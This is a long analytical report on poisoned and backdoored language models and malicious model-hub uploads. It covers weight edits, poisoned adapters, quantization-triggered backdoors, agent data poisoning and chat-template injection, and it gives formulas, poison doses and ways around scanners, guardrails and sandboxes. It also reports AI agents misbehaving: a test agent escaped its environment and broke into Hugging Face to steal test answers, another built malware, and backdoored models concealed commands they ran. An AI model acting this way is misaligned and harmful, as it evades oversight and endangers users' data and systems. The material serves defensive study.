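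Huynh and Hardouin demonstrated such tampering in *PoisonGPT* (2023). They worked at Mithril Security, which was developing a tool to certify the origin of models. They used ROME, an existing editing method, to make GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, name Yuri Gagarin as the first man to land on the moon. They then uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h". According to the AI Incident Database, the page carried a warning that this was not the real EleutherAI, but no mention that the model had been altered. Hugging Face disabled the repository after the two researchers revealed what they had done.

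The edited model's accuracy differed from the original's by only 0.1% on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language. This is weak evidence that the edit had no side effects, because ToxiGen doesn't test knowledge about astronauts. The result does show that a general benchmark can miss a false fact. But the edit had no secret trigger, so anyone who asked about the moon landing could see the error, and an attacker would do better to change a fact that users rarely check.

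Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *BadEdit*, adapted editing to plant backdoors with triggers. A trigger word can appear in any sentence, and the model represents it differently each time, so changing the result for a single *k* is not enough. BadEdit collects several representations of the trigger and aims for a change Δ that keeps this sum small:

‖(*W* + Δ)*K* − *V*‖ + ‖(*W* + Δ)*K*_b − *V*_b‖.

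*K* and *V* are the layer's existing inputs and results, so the first term preserves the model's knowledge. *K*_b contains the trigger's representations and *V*_b contains the results the attacker wants, so the second term installs the backdoor.

BadEdit needed 15 examples and about two minutes, and its attack succeeded close to 100% of the time. When the researchers instead trained GPT2-XL, an older model, on 15 examples in the usual way, the attack succeeded 74% of the time and the score on an unrelated question-answering task fell by about 25%, a loss large enough that a user could notice it.

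The method in *BadEdit* needs few resources to implant simple behaviour. The paper mostly tested it on classification, single facts and the sentiment of replies. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes whether it works for more complex text generation as an open question.

### Poisoned adapters

An attacker can publish a small adapter for a base model without changing the base model itself. In September 2026, the software company Red Hat reproduced an earlier demonstration of this attack on a Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights. The adapter was a 35 MB file, and training it took 270 examples and about six and a half minutes on one consumer graphics card.

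The adapter was meant for an assistant in a drug-research laboratory. When a message contained confidential research data, the model emailed the data to an outside address and then gave an ordinary reply. The trigger was the subject matter, so there was no fixed phrase to search for. More than half of the training examples were harmless, including routine emails to colleagues, so the model learned to use email normally otherwise.

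The published test had only four prompts. The model leaked data on both prompts with confidential data and behaved normally on the other two. A user who read only the replies would see nothing wrong, although the email would appear in the record of the assistant's actions. The test shows that the attack takes few resources, but not how reliable it is or whether it works as easily on larger models. Red Hat also sells products that defend against the attack.

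Some serving software can also load adapters while the model is running. This feature is off by default in the program that Red Hat used. If an operator turns it on and leaves it exposed, an attacker who can reach the server can load a poisoned adapter, use it and remove it without changing the base model's files.

### Backdoors that appear after compression

Quantization compresses a model by rounding its weights. If weights are rounded to the nearest tenth, every weight between 0.25 and 0.35 becomes 0.3. Many different models therefore compress to the same one, so an attacker can publish a well-behaved model that becomes malicious when a user quantizes it.

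Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, describe three steps. The attacker first trains a malicious model. Next, the attacker works out the interval from *L* to *U* within which each weight *w* can move without changing its rounded value. Finally, the attacker trains the model on clean data and, after every step, pushes any weight that has left its interval back to the edge:

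*w* ← clip(*w* − η∇*L*_c, *L*, *U*),

where *L*_c measures errors on the clean data and η sets the size of the step. The clean training removes the malicious behaviour at full precision, but rounding restores the malicious model exactly.

In *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024), one tampered model wrote secure code 82.6% of the time at full precision and less than 3% of the time after compression to 8 bits per weight. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) extended the attack to GGUF, a more complex family of formats popular for running models on personal computers. In tests of three models and nine GGUF types, the full and compressed versions differed by 88.7 percentage points in how often they wrote insecure code and by 30.1 points in how often they refused harmless requests.

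The attacker needs no access to the user's machine but has to guess how the user will compress the model. Dardini and colleagues trained two English–Ukrainian translation models to swap the words for friend and enemy in military messages. At full precision, neither model swapped any of the tested terms. After compression, they swapped between 56% and 85% of them. In a further test, the researchers designed the attack for one 8-bit method and then compressed the models in other ways. One model swapped 84% of the terms under the expected method, 46% under one 4-bit method and 5% under two others. The other model's rate fell from 86% to single digits under all three 4-bit methods. Rounding intervals differ between methods, so weights that stay within the intervals of one method may fall outside those of another.

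Compression also lowered the models' scores on a standard measure of translation quality by 2 to 6 points. A careful user might notice the drop but could easily attribute it to the quality loss that compression normally causes. The messages were synthetic and followed templates, which may have made the swaps easier to learn than in real communications.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) combined this idea with a poisoned adapter in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*. The base model is sound, and the attacker doesn't change it. At full precision, a layer with an adapter computes (*W* + *BA*)*x*, where *x* is the input, *W* holds the base weights and *BA* is the adapter. After the user compresses the base model by rounding its weights to *Q*(*W*), the layer computes (*Q*(*W*) + *BA*)*x*. The researchers trained the adapter to respond to the difference between *W* and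 *Q*(*W*), so compression activates the attack.

The researchers built three such adapters, for content moderation, financial sentiment and choosing which software function to call. Each changed the decision for a single kind of input, for example by marking requests about a prohibited subject as safe. At full precision, the attack success rate was at most 7.33%, and the untampered moderation adapter made the same error as often as the tampered one. Across five 4-bit compression methods, the rate ranged from 47.67% to 100%. It was 40% to 78% with 4-bit software that the researchers had not trained the adapters for. Compression to 8 bits raised it to only 12% to 16%.

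On other inputs, the compressed models usually performed about as well with a poisoned adapter as with a clean one. In one of the 15 combinations of task and method, however, a combined accuracy score fell from 98.8% to 84.9%. Testing only the full-precision model will miss the attack. Li, Zhu and colleagues detected the poisoned adapters in at least 99% of trials by running the same labelled examples before and after compression and comparing the results.

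### Model-as-a-Trojan: a popular-looking fine-tune that steals secrets

*Model-as-a-Trojan*, published in October 2026 by two researchers at the software company JFrog, tests a malicious model that an attacker could publish as an ordinary community fine-tune. The researchers trained an adapter for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights. Training used 1,847 examples and took about three hours on one workstation.

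The attack begins only if the model has a tool for running commands. The model then starts the conversation by reading a secret, such as an access key, from its environment and sending it to the attacker. After that, it answers the user's question and does not repeat the theft. Without the tool, it behaves like a normal chatbot, so a tester who only chats with it sees nothing unusual. The model sends the secret through name lookups, the requests computers make to find a website's address. Sandboxes, the closed environments in which agents often run, tend to allow these lookups even when they block other traffic.

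The researchers tried five formats for calling tools under nine conditions, and the model did what they wanted in all 45 combinations, though not all of these were thefts. In 25 combinations, the model had a secret and a working connection, and it issued the command. In 15, the command failed quietly because something it needed, such as the network, was missing. In the remaining five, the model had no tool and did nothing.

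In a separate test, a firewall blocked everything except name lookups, and the secret still got out in five of six formats. Allowing lookups only for approved names stopped the theft. Telling the model not to run commands failed in all 20 trials. When the researchers asked it what it had run, its answers never revealed the command.

On 12 ordinary chat and coding tasks, the backdoored model got all 12 right and the original got 11. Twelve tasks are enough to rule out obvious damage, but not a moderate loss of ability. The backdoored model also ran an unnecessary command before starting each coding task. Unlike a rare trigger word, a command tool is present whenever the model works as an agent, so anyone who tested the model with tools and read the log could see the command in the first conversation.

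### Kerkoporta: backdoors in coding agents

Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Northeastern University and Microsoft planted backdoors in models for coding agents, which can read files, run programs and edit code over many steps (*Kerkoporta*, November 2026). They used two open models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, with 4 and 9 billion weights. The trigger was text the agent reads while it works, such as text in a software project's files. Depending on the version, the triggered agent deleted the user's working files, leaked the user's commands or opened the computer to remote control.

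The researchers fine-tuned the models on about 2,400 correctly solved coding tasks plus poisoned examples. Each poisoned example had a matching clean one without the trigger, so that the model would learn to react only to the trigger. They then tested the agents on five software projects that were not in the training data. The attack never worked when the poisoned examples equaled 10% or less of the number of original tasks. At 25%, it succeeded in 33% to 63% of trials, and at 50%, in 84% to 95%.

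In the 50% setting, a quarter of the whole training set was poisoned, counting the matching clean examples, since 0.5 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.25. No outsider could reach that share by posting on the web, but someone who runs the training would only need to prepare about 1,200 examples.

The poisoned training made the models worse at normal work, so the researchers used a short stage of reinforcement learning on clean tasks to repair the damage. The table gives average scores, in percent, on TerminalBench-Lite (tasks in a computer terminal) and SWE-bench Verified (500 real software problems).

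| Model | Benchmark | Original | After poisoning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights | TerminalBench-Lite | 31.0 | 24.1 | 35.6 |
| 4 billion weights | SWE-bench Verified | 42.9 | 38.1 | 40.9 |
| 9 billion weights | TerminalBench-Lite | 40.9 | 35.8 | 36.5 |
| 9 billion weights | SWE-bench Verified | 54.3 | 47.4 | 47.3 |

The repair barely affected the backdoor. The attack success rate went from 94.8% to 96.2% in the smaller model and from 84.1% to 83.8% in the larger one. Backdoors also survived safety training in the earlier Sleeper Agents experiments.

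Syros and colleagues argue that a backdoored model can outperform the original, which would give people a reason to adopt it. Their results support this for the smaller model on one benchmark. The larger model scored 4.4 and 7.0 points below the original, a gap that users could notice if they ran both. Much of the gap came from tasks that ran out of time. Excluding those tasks, the larger model beat the original on TerminalBench-Lite, by 57.8% to 51.3%, and came within 1.3 points of it on SWE-bench Verified. But users would still have an agent that often fails to finish its tasks.

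The backdoor almost never activated without its trigger. When the backdoor activated, the agent's final reply could mention only the user's task, though its written reasoning also referred to the trigger. Poisoned examples without this reasoning produced almost no successful attacks on unfamiliar projects, so a user of these models who read the reasoning would have had a chance to spot the backdoor.

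The attack's success also depended on the program that connects the model to the computer. In Claude Code, which the researchers had used to prepare the poisoned examples, the attack succeeded in 97% of trials with the smaller model and 91% with the larger. In Codex, which runs commands through a different tool, the rates were 37% and 63%. The researchers also made versions that reacted only when Claude Code offered a particular tool. These never attacked in other programs, so testing them there would have missed the backdoor even with the right trigger.

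This attack takes more skill than the others, but it does not require a supplier's resources. The poisoning stage ran on one data-centre graphics processor and the repair stage on four.

### Why safe file formats and malware scanners do not help

A data-only format such as safetensors keeps out hidden programs, but it can still hold all the backdoors described here, because they consist only of model weights. In *Model-as-a-Trojan*, the model generates, piece by piece, the command that steals the secret when the conditions are right, so the command itself is not written in the weights file. The agent program then runs it like any other command.

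A malware scanner looks for executable code or patterns from known malware, and poisoned weights contain neither. A list of known bad files would not help much either, because training the same backdoor again produces different weights. Simple statistics on the weights can also look normal. In the moderation adapter that Li, Zhu and colleagues poisoned, the overall size of the weight changes was 14.85, compared with 14.82 for the clean adapter. Researchers are developing detectors that analyse weights or behaviour in more depth than a malware scanner does.

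Comparing hashes would have exposed PoisonGPT, but it doesn't work against a malicious new fine-tune or adapter, because the weights are supposed to differ from the original's and the attacker is the one publishing them.

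## What attacks have been found on public model repositories?

Attackers on public model hubs have used simpler methods than planting backdoors in weights, which researchers have shown is possible. They have hidden ordinary malware in a model's files, added malicious scripts to the download, or changed the small program that prepares the user's messages for the model.

### Five malicious models among 3.27 million

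On 26 November 2026, a researcher at the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that five of them were malicious and that users had downloaded these 2,428 times by the next day. All five contained models in GGUF, a format family popular on personal computers, and all five attacks used the chat template.

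A chat model receives a conversation as one continuous text, with markers that show where each message begins and who wrote it. A program called the chat template assembles this text. Developers write it in Jinja2, a language for filling in text templates, and publish it with the weights. The user's software runs the template before every reply, but Elliott (2026) points out in *The Program You Never Read* that hardly anyone looks at it.

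An attacker can exploit the template because it can add text that reaches the model but does not appear in the chat window. In the insurer example, an attacker could leave the weights unchanged and write a template that looks for "marigold" and, if it appears, adds an instruction to approve the claim. The insurer would see the same symptom as with a backdoor in the weights, but a reviewer can read a template and replace it.

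Three of the five repositories came from an account called timdedid and held identical copies of a small Qwen model, advertised to people who work in security. When the user's latest message contained a phrase that begins many everyday questions, the template inserted a fake system instruction to download a script and run it in a hidden window. This could work only if the model was running as an agent with permission to execute commands and followed the instruction. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

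The other two came from an account called Mir2k. Their files had a Windows program attached after the weights. Software that loads GGUF files never reads that part, so the models worked normally. The attacker uploaded them with harmless templates on 22 and 24 November, then replaced the templates on 26 November with ones that made the model begin each answer with a command. If the user ran the command, it extracted the hidden program from the model file and started it. The program could steal saved passwords, record keystrokes and the webcam, and mine cryptocurrency. *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026) emphasises that loading the model was not enough to infect a computer.

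The download count is a poor measure of the number of victims. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026), the two Mir2k models accounted for 1,946 of the 2,428 downloads. Anyone who downloaded them before 26 November got the hidden program but not the template that prompts the user to start it. Nobody knows how many computers the attackers infected.

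Hugging Face disabled all five repositories. By then the count had reached 2,807, according to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026). On 29 November, Cornelißen found a copy of one timdedid model still on Ollama, another hub, where it had 173 downloads.

Cornelißen notes that the hub's virus scanner checks only files smaller than 2 GB, so it was unlikely to help. One of the Mir2k models had 9 billion weights, which take up about 4.5 GB even at 4 bits each.

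### How common are malicious models?

Faisal reports that 226,310 of the repositories in the scan contained GGUF files. The scan therefore gives two rates:

5 / 3,273,389 ≈ 1 in 655,000 public repositories

5 / 226,310 ≈ 1 in 45,000 GGUF repositories

The second rate is more useful to someone who downloads GGUF models. An organisation that picked 100 GGUF repositories at random would have had about a 0.2% chance of getting at least one of the five.

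However, people do not choose models at random. All five models were labelled "uncensored" or something similar, meaning that someone had removed the supplier's safety training. Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with such labels in July 2026, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). For a user looking for such a model, the rate would be closer to 1 in 1,300. This figure is rough because the count was four months old by the time of the scan and included other file types.

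All these rates are probably too low. The scan covered a single day, and malicious repositories often stay online for only a few days. Hugging Face had removed 13 repositories from a different attack two days before the scan.

The scan also could not detect backdoors in the weights, because Düzgün read the templates and looked for extra data in the files without running any model. Malspark's free tool, gguf-radar, works the same way. It can rebuild a suspicious file without the hidden program, but it copies the weights unchanged, so any backdoor in them would remain.

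Other counts are far higher. The security company Protect AI found "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of more than 4 million models, or about 1 in 77, according to AI Shield Daily (2026). The 4 million figure probably does not refer to public repositories, since Düzgün counted only 3.27 million of those half a year later. More importantly, a suspicious file is not necessarily an attack. According to an Ars Technica report recounted by l33tdawg (2024), JFrog flagged about 100 models in 2024 but considered only 10 "truly malicious", and most of the flagged models seemed to be harmless tests by researchers or curious users.

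### Which files can run code when a user loads them?

The oldest danger comes from pickle, a Python file format that can contain code. Python runs the code when it loads the file, so an attacker can use it to take remote control of the computer, for example. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that 95% of the models JFrog flagged used PyTorch, a machine-learning library that traditionally saves weights as pickle files.

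Attackers kept using malicious pickle files after hubs began to scan for them. According to heise online's *Hugging Face*, such files gave attackers remote access to computers that loaded them from Hugging Face, in a case ReversingLabs named nullifAI. The attackers had designed the files to get past the hub's scanner, according to The Next Web (2026). *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a supposed language model that consisted of a single 10 KB pickle file. Users downloaded it 108 times in three days, and none of the hub's scanners had flagged it.

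The second danger is code that comes with the model. Some models have a design that standard software does not support, so their makers supply Python files to run them. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, runs these files only if the user turns on a setting called trust_remote_code. With that setting on, a stranger's code can run before the software has read any weights, so storing the weights in a safe format does not protect against it.

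The table shows what each part of a download can do and how a user can lose the protection.

| Part of the download | Can it run code on loading? | What undoes the protection |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle file | Yes, but PyTorch 2.6 and later block malicious instructions by default | An older version, or turning off the weights_only setting |
| Python files supplied with the model | Only if the user allows it | Turning on trust_remote_code, or a flaw in the library |
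| Safetensors file | No; it holds only data, and the loader rejects extra bytes | Nothing in the format, but other files in the same download can still be dangerous |
| GGUF file | No, though unread bytes at the end can hide a program | A user or agent runs a command that extracts the program |
| Chat template | It runs before each reply, normally in a restricted environment | A server that processes templates without the restrictions |

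Safetensors models also have chat templates, usually in a separate file, so an attacker could use the timdedid method on them. But the attacker could not attach a program to the weights the way Mir2k did.

### An AI agent that stole its own passwords

ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a fake Llama model that JFrog reported on 24 November 2026. Instead of weights, the fake contained a program for stealing passwords and access keys. JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent called ARTEX, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, had built, uploaded and tested it, but could not identify the person directing the agent.

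The attacker had set the program to run if the user allowed custom code, if an unprotected system loaded one of two pickle files, or if a server processed the chat template without restrictions. It would then collect secrets from the computer and upload them to the attacker's page on Hugging Face. Many companies allow traffic to that site, so the upload might not stand out.

The agent's own computer was the first to run the program. Fourteen seconds after uploading the model, the agent tested it and published its own access key for OpenAI's models and its database password. Five hours later, it uploaded a second fake under a new account name. This one contained only code, with no weights or pickle files, and Hugging Face's checks raised no warning.

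Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the attacker's repositories that day. Only two posed as usable models, while nine were tests and two were for storing stolen data. JFrog found no sign of a real victim, so the case matters mainly because an agent did so much of the work that someone could repeat the attack under many names with little effort.

### Imitation Qwen2 models that mined cryptocurrency

In October 2026, the security company Pluto Security reported an attack with clearer effects. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) describes 31 malicious repositories from seven accounts, downloaded more than 32,000 times in total. The repositories were disguised as small test versions of Qwen2 and targeted people who run models on servers with powerful graphics cards.

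If the user had turned on trust_remote_code, the attacker's script ran before the model loaded, so the attack needed no software flaw. The most popular repository, with 28,412 downloads, contained no neural network. Its script installed a cryptocurrency miner, disguised it as part of the operating system and removed any rival miners. Some versions also gave the attacker remote access to the server, so deleting the miner would not necessarily end the intrusion.

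Hugging Face's automatic scanners did not detect the threat because they checked for known malware and dangerous file formats, and the attacker had used ordinary Python code. Hugging Face removed the first group of accounts after complaints, but 19 new repositories appeared within days.

Pluto Security estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000. It also saw nine machines, apparently in the same cluster, begin mining at the same time and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator noticed. This is better evidence of infections than the download count, which can include automated and repeat downloads.

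Attackers can also inflate a repository's download count to make it look trustworthy. In May 2026, the security company HiddenLayer (2026) found a copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter among the most popular repositories on Hugging Face, with more than 200,000 downloads. The copy included a script that installed password-stealing software on Windows computers. Most of the 667 accounts that had liked the repository seemed to be automatically generated, and the downloads may have been fake too, according to Claw Times.

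Some criminals use Hugging Face without pretending to offer a model. *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (Satou, April 2026) describes an attacker who spread malware through an ordinary software package and used Hugging Face to store the malware and the stolen data. *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that in December attackers filled Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub with thousands of pages for fake game cheats that led to malware. An organisation that counts every malicious page on a hub as a poisoned model would greatly overestimate the risk from poisoned models.

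### Flaws that bypass the safe settings

Refusing custom code would have stopped the Qwen2 attack, but the setting that does this has not always worked. In June 2026, Pluto Security disclosed a flaw in Transformers that let a model's configuration file run an attacker's code during a normal load, even with trust_remote_code off. The flaw affected versions 4.56.0 through 5.2.x, according to SecurityBrief Asia's *Hugging Face Transformers flaw enabled remote code* (2026).

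The security company Zafran found similar flaws in Diffusers, another Hugging Face library. Mascellino (2026) explains in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* that the library checked the model for custom code at one moment and loaded the code at another. One version of the attack required changing the configuration file during a gap of about 0.3 seconds. Another version required only a file with a particular name. Hugging Face fixed these flaws in version 0.38.0, released on 1 May.

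Researchers made both discoveries. Unit 42, a security research group, also showed that an attacker can re-register the abandoned name of a deleted or transferred model. Software that fetches the model only by name would then download the attacker's version.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

An attacker who broke into the hub could tamper with models from suppliers that users already trust. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, though apparently not to tamper with models. OpenAI was testing the agent's ability to find and exploit software flaws. The agent escaped its test environment and tried to steal the test's answers from Hugging Face, according to the company's reconstruction, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

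The agent got in through a malicious dataset. Hugging Face automatically processes the datasets that users upload, and the agent used this system first to read secret keys and then to run its own code. Between 9 and 13 July it carried out about 17,600 recorded actions and spread through the company's internal systems.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reported access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. In a fuller account on 27 July, the company reported that the agent had accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the test's challenges and solutions. No other customer-facing models or datasets were affected.

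The agent came close to a much more serious attack because it obtained permission to change the company's source code. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a later review found no unauthorised changes, and published software packages matched their expected fingerprints. These findings come from Hugging Face's own investigation, and noze notes that no outside investigator had confirmed them. Still, there is no evidence that any user received an altered model because of the intrusion.

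### Has anyone used a backdoor in the weights?

The investigators of these attacks reported no backdoor learned in the weights, and they cited no confirmed case elsewhere. PoisonGPT was a research demonstration, and chat-template poisoning began as one too. Düzgün credits Pillar Security with demonstrating chat-template poisoning in July 2025, and other researchers later tested it on 18 models. It appeared in real attacks about sixteen months after the first demonstration.

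The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that no such backdoors exist on the hubs, because the hubs' scanners would miss them. But criminals have had little reason to train one, because a short script can steal passwords or mine cryptocurrency immediately, whatever the model does.

A ban on fine-tuning would not have stopped any of these incidents. The Qwen2 script ran before the model loaded, and the most popular fake had no weights to fine-tune. The poisoned templates affected people who used the models as downloaded. The agent that entered Hugging Face exploited the company's own data processing, so customers' training rules made no difference. To avoid the malicious downloads, an organisation would have had to check who published a model, reject custom code and review its template before using the model.

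## What can poisoned fine-tuning data do to a sound model?

A ban on fine-tuning addresses a different danger from those investigators found on public hubs. An organisation can download a sound model from an honest supplier and then train a backdoor into it if an outsider has tampered with the fine-tuning examples. In experiments, 100 poisoned examples were enough to make an agent leak customers' data almost every time the trigger appeared, while it did its normal work as well as before.

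### Why fine-tuning data is an easier target

*On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) says fine-tuning is arguably easier to attack than pre-training. Fine-tuning datasets are smaller, and developers may not have fully vetted their sources. Some come from public collections or contractors, and others consist of user ratings or recorded agent sessions. Someone who contributes to such a dataset doesn't need a web crawler to collect the poisoned text, and the text doesn't have to pass a supplier's filters.

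Souly and colleagues found that in fine-tuning, as in pre-training, the success of a poisoning attack depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly on their share of the dataset. An organisation therefore cannot protect itself just by adding clean examples.

Fine-tuning does give each example more influence in other ways. Developers often train on the same examples several times. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) made five passes over the data, so 100 poisoned examples appeared 500 times in total during training. Fine-tuning is also usually the last stage, with no later training to weaken the backdoor. And the model can already follow instructions and use tools, so the poison only has to connect a trigger to an action.

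### Poisoned examples in an agent's training data

Boisvert and colleagues tested three attacks on agents in *Malice in Agentland*, presented at a conference in May 2026. An attacker could supply poisoned examples, manipulate the websites or tools that a developer uses to record examples, or publish a base model that already has a backdoor.

The experiments used two benchmarks. In τ-Bench, an agent serves the customers of a shop or an airline by calling software functions. In WebArena, it carries out tasks on websites. In both, the attacker aimed to make the agent send private information to an outside server.

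For the shop, Boisvert and colleagues had a large Qwen model serve simulated customers and kept 4,000 successful sessions. They then added poisoned sessions in which a customer's record contained the trigger, an ordinary-looking privacy notice. The agent responded to the notice by sending the customer's details to the attacker, then finished the customer's request as usual. The researchers fine-tuned smaller Qwen models on the mixture.

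Forty poisoned sessions had no effect, and 80 made the attack succeed in about 1% of tests. With 100, or 2.5% of the number of clean sessions, it succeeded in 97%. Where this jump occurs probably depends on the model and the training run, so 80 is not a safe limit.

The WebArena training data had 45,000 examples, each consisting of a web page and the agent's next action. Here the trigger was an invisible element of the page. The attack needed at least 225 poisoned examples to succeed at all, and with 454, or 1% of the data, it succeeded in 99.1% of tests.

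A trigger made of ordinary words was far easier to plant than a random string. With 5% of the WebArena data poisoned, a 100-token trigger in ordinary language worked in 98.2% of tests, while a random one of the same length worked in 8.4%. With 25% poisoned, the random trigger worked in 59.0% of tests, but the agent's success on ordinary tasks fell from 21.6% to 11.4%. An attacker therefore has good reason to choose a trigger in ordinary language, which a reviewer would also find unremarkable.

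In the main experiments, the poisoned agents completed about as many tasks as agents trained on clean data, and more than the original models. A developer who looked only at task scores would conclude that the fine-tuning had worked.

#### Safety filters missed most of the poison

Boisvert and colleagues ran the training data through four guardrail models, which flag harmful text. None caught more than 7.8% of the poisoned examples. The one that caught the most also flagged 51.8% of the clean shop sessions, because they contained addresses and payment details.

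Sending data to a web address is a normal action for many agents. It is malicious here only because the customer did not ask for it, so a filter has to compare the action with the rest of the session to detect the problem. Even strong general models did this unreliably when the researchers had them judge the agents' actions. GPT-5 mini caught every malicious action in WebArena without a false alarm, but in τ-Bench it caught none and wrongly flagged 89% of harmless cases.

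### Corrupting the recorded sessions of a teacher agent

When a developer trains a cheaper "student" model on recorded sessions of a strong "teacher" agent, an attacker can also corrupt those recordings. If a page or tool contains hidden instructions and the teacher obeys them, the recording trains the student to obey such instructions too.

In the shop experiment, the attacker controlled a tool that appeared to log sessions for legal compliance. Its output included an instruction for the teacher to send the customer's details to an outside server. This poisoned 200 of the 4,000 sessions. In WebArena, hidden text on web pages poisoned 1,242 of the 54,000 examples. Other models described the goal of each WebArena session and discarded sessions that made little sense, but these 1,242 examples were not removed.

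Hidden instructions can fool even an agent that hasn't been poisoned, so Boisvert and colleagues also tried the same instructions on the student models before fine-tuning. The instructions worked in 17% of tests in τ-Bench and 41% in WebArena. After fine-tuning on the poisoned sessions, they worked in 100% of tests in τ-Bench and 91.65% in WebArena.

Some of this increase may come from the student becoming more capable. The WebArena student completed only 0.6% of its ordinary tasks before fine-tuning and 16.3% afterwards, and an agent that can barely operate a browser will also fail at some of the attacker's tasks. A student fine-tuned on clean sessions would be a better comparison. The attacker must also show the deployed agent the same instructions again, which makes this backdoor easier to notice than one triggered by a privacy notice.

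One guardrail model, AprielGuard, did much better on this data than on the directly poisoned examples. It found 69.3% of the poisoned WebArena examples and flagged no clean ones. Filtering would have left about 380 poisoned examples. Boisvert and colleagues consider that more than enough, but their direct attack barely worked with 225 examples and worked almost always with 454, so the effect of 380 is uncertain. In τ-Bench, the best filter found only 20.8% of the poisoned sessions. That would leave 158, well above the 100 that were enough in the direct attack.

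### Clean data on top of a poisoned base model

In the remaining attack, the developer's data are clean but the base model already has a backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues first trained models on data with a poison rate of 50% for τ-Bench and 25% for WebArena. They then fine-tuned the models on clean examples, as an unsuspecting customer would.

For τ-Bench, the clean data consisted of 1,000 to 5,000 examples, only 70 of which came from the airline tasks in the test. The attack success rate stayed above 90%. For WebArena, the clean examples came from the same collection that had been poisoned earlier, which should have given the model the best chance to unlearn the behaviour, but the rate stayed at 100%. The heavy initial poisoning may have made these backdoors unusually durable.

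A detector called Watch the Weights did not help either. It finds the directions in which fine-tuning changed a model's weights and looks for unusual activity along them when the model runs. It caught every attack but also flagged 97% of harmless τ-Bench tasks and all harmless WebArena tasks, because they differed from the examples the researchers had used to calibrate it. An organisation that used this base model without fine-tuning it would get the backdoor too.

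### Poisoned datasets for coding agents

Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, security researchers at Microsoft, warned about the same two routes in *Trained to betray*, a post of 12 November 2026. They discuss how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can make coding agents run an attacker's code. Three of them, Minnich, Bullwinkel and Severi, also worked on the Kerkoporta experiments, in which poisoned coding agents deleted files or opened the computer to remote control.

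In Kerkoporta, the attacker trains the model and publishes it. Much of the attack would also work through a dataset, since the poison is a set of recorded coding sessions that a developer could download and train on. But Syros and colleagues also chose which parts of each poisoned session the model learned to imitate, and someone who only supplies data cannot control that.

The backdoor worked more reliably on tasks from the collection used for training than on the unfamiliar software projects. With 25 poisoned sessions for every 100 clean ones, the attack succeeded in 86% to 100% of trials on the familiar tasks and 33% to 63% of trials on the unfamiliar projects. With 10 or fewer for every 100, it still worked in some of the tests on familiar tasks.

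Results on familiar tasks may be the better guide for an organisation that fine-tunes an agent on its own kind of work. Boisvert and colleagues also tested their agents in the same shop or on the same websites as in training, which probably explains part of the difference between their 100 poisoned sessions and the 600 or more in Kerkoporta. The training methods differed too, with Boisvert and colleagues updating all the weights and Syros and colleagues training an adapter.

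The agent's written reasoning in the poisoned coding sessions refers to the trigger, which a careful reader could notice. The attack depended less on this reasoning when the tasks were familiar. Without it, the 9-billion-weight model still attacked in 60.9% of trials on such tasks. An attacker who knows what work the agent will do may therefore be able to leave out the reasoning, which is the most obvious clue.

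### Are larger models easier to poison?

Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights. Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 (0.5% to 2%) were poisoned. One kind of poison taught the model to answer harmful requests, another to be biased against a politician, and a third to write insecure code if the prompt gave a later year.

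They scored each model's behaviour from 0 to 1 before and after fine-tuning and related the increase to the number of weights *N*:

increase in score = α + β log *N*,

with adjustments for the model family and the amount of poison. A positive β means that larger models learn more of the bad behaviour. After five passes, β was 0.063 for harmful requests and 0.040 for political bias, and both results were statistically significant. If the logarithm is natural, as is usual, a model ten times larger would have gained about 0.15 more on harmful requests. For insecure code, the only one of the three with a trigger, β was 0.024 and could have been due to chance (p = 0.129).

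Larger versions of Gemma 2 appeared harder to poison, the opposite of the overall trend. With Gemma 2 excluded, the trend for insecure code also became significant after the first pass. But Bowen and colleagues chose to exclude Gemma 2 after seeing the results, so this analysis is weaker evidence.

Other experiments don't show a steady rise with model size either. Using a fixed dose of 200 poisoned sessions, Boisvert and colleagues succeeded in 47% of tests with a model of 3 billion weights and in 99.7% with models of 7, 14 and 32 billion. Once the rate is near 100%, it has little room to rise in larger models, so smaller doses would be needed to see a trend. The results do show that size alone doesn't protect a model.

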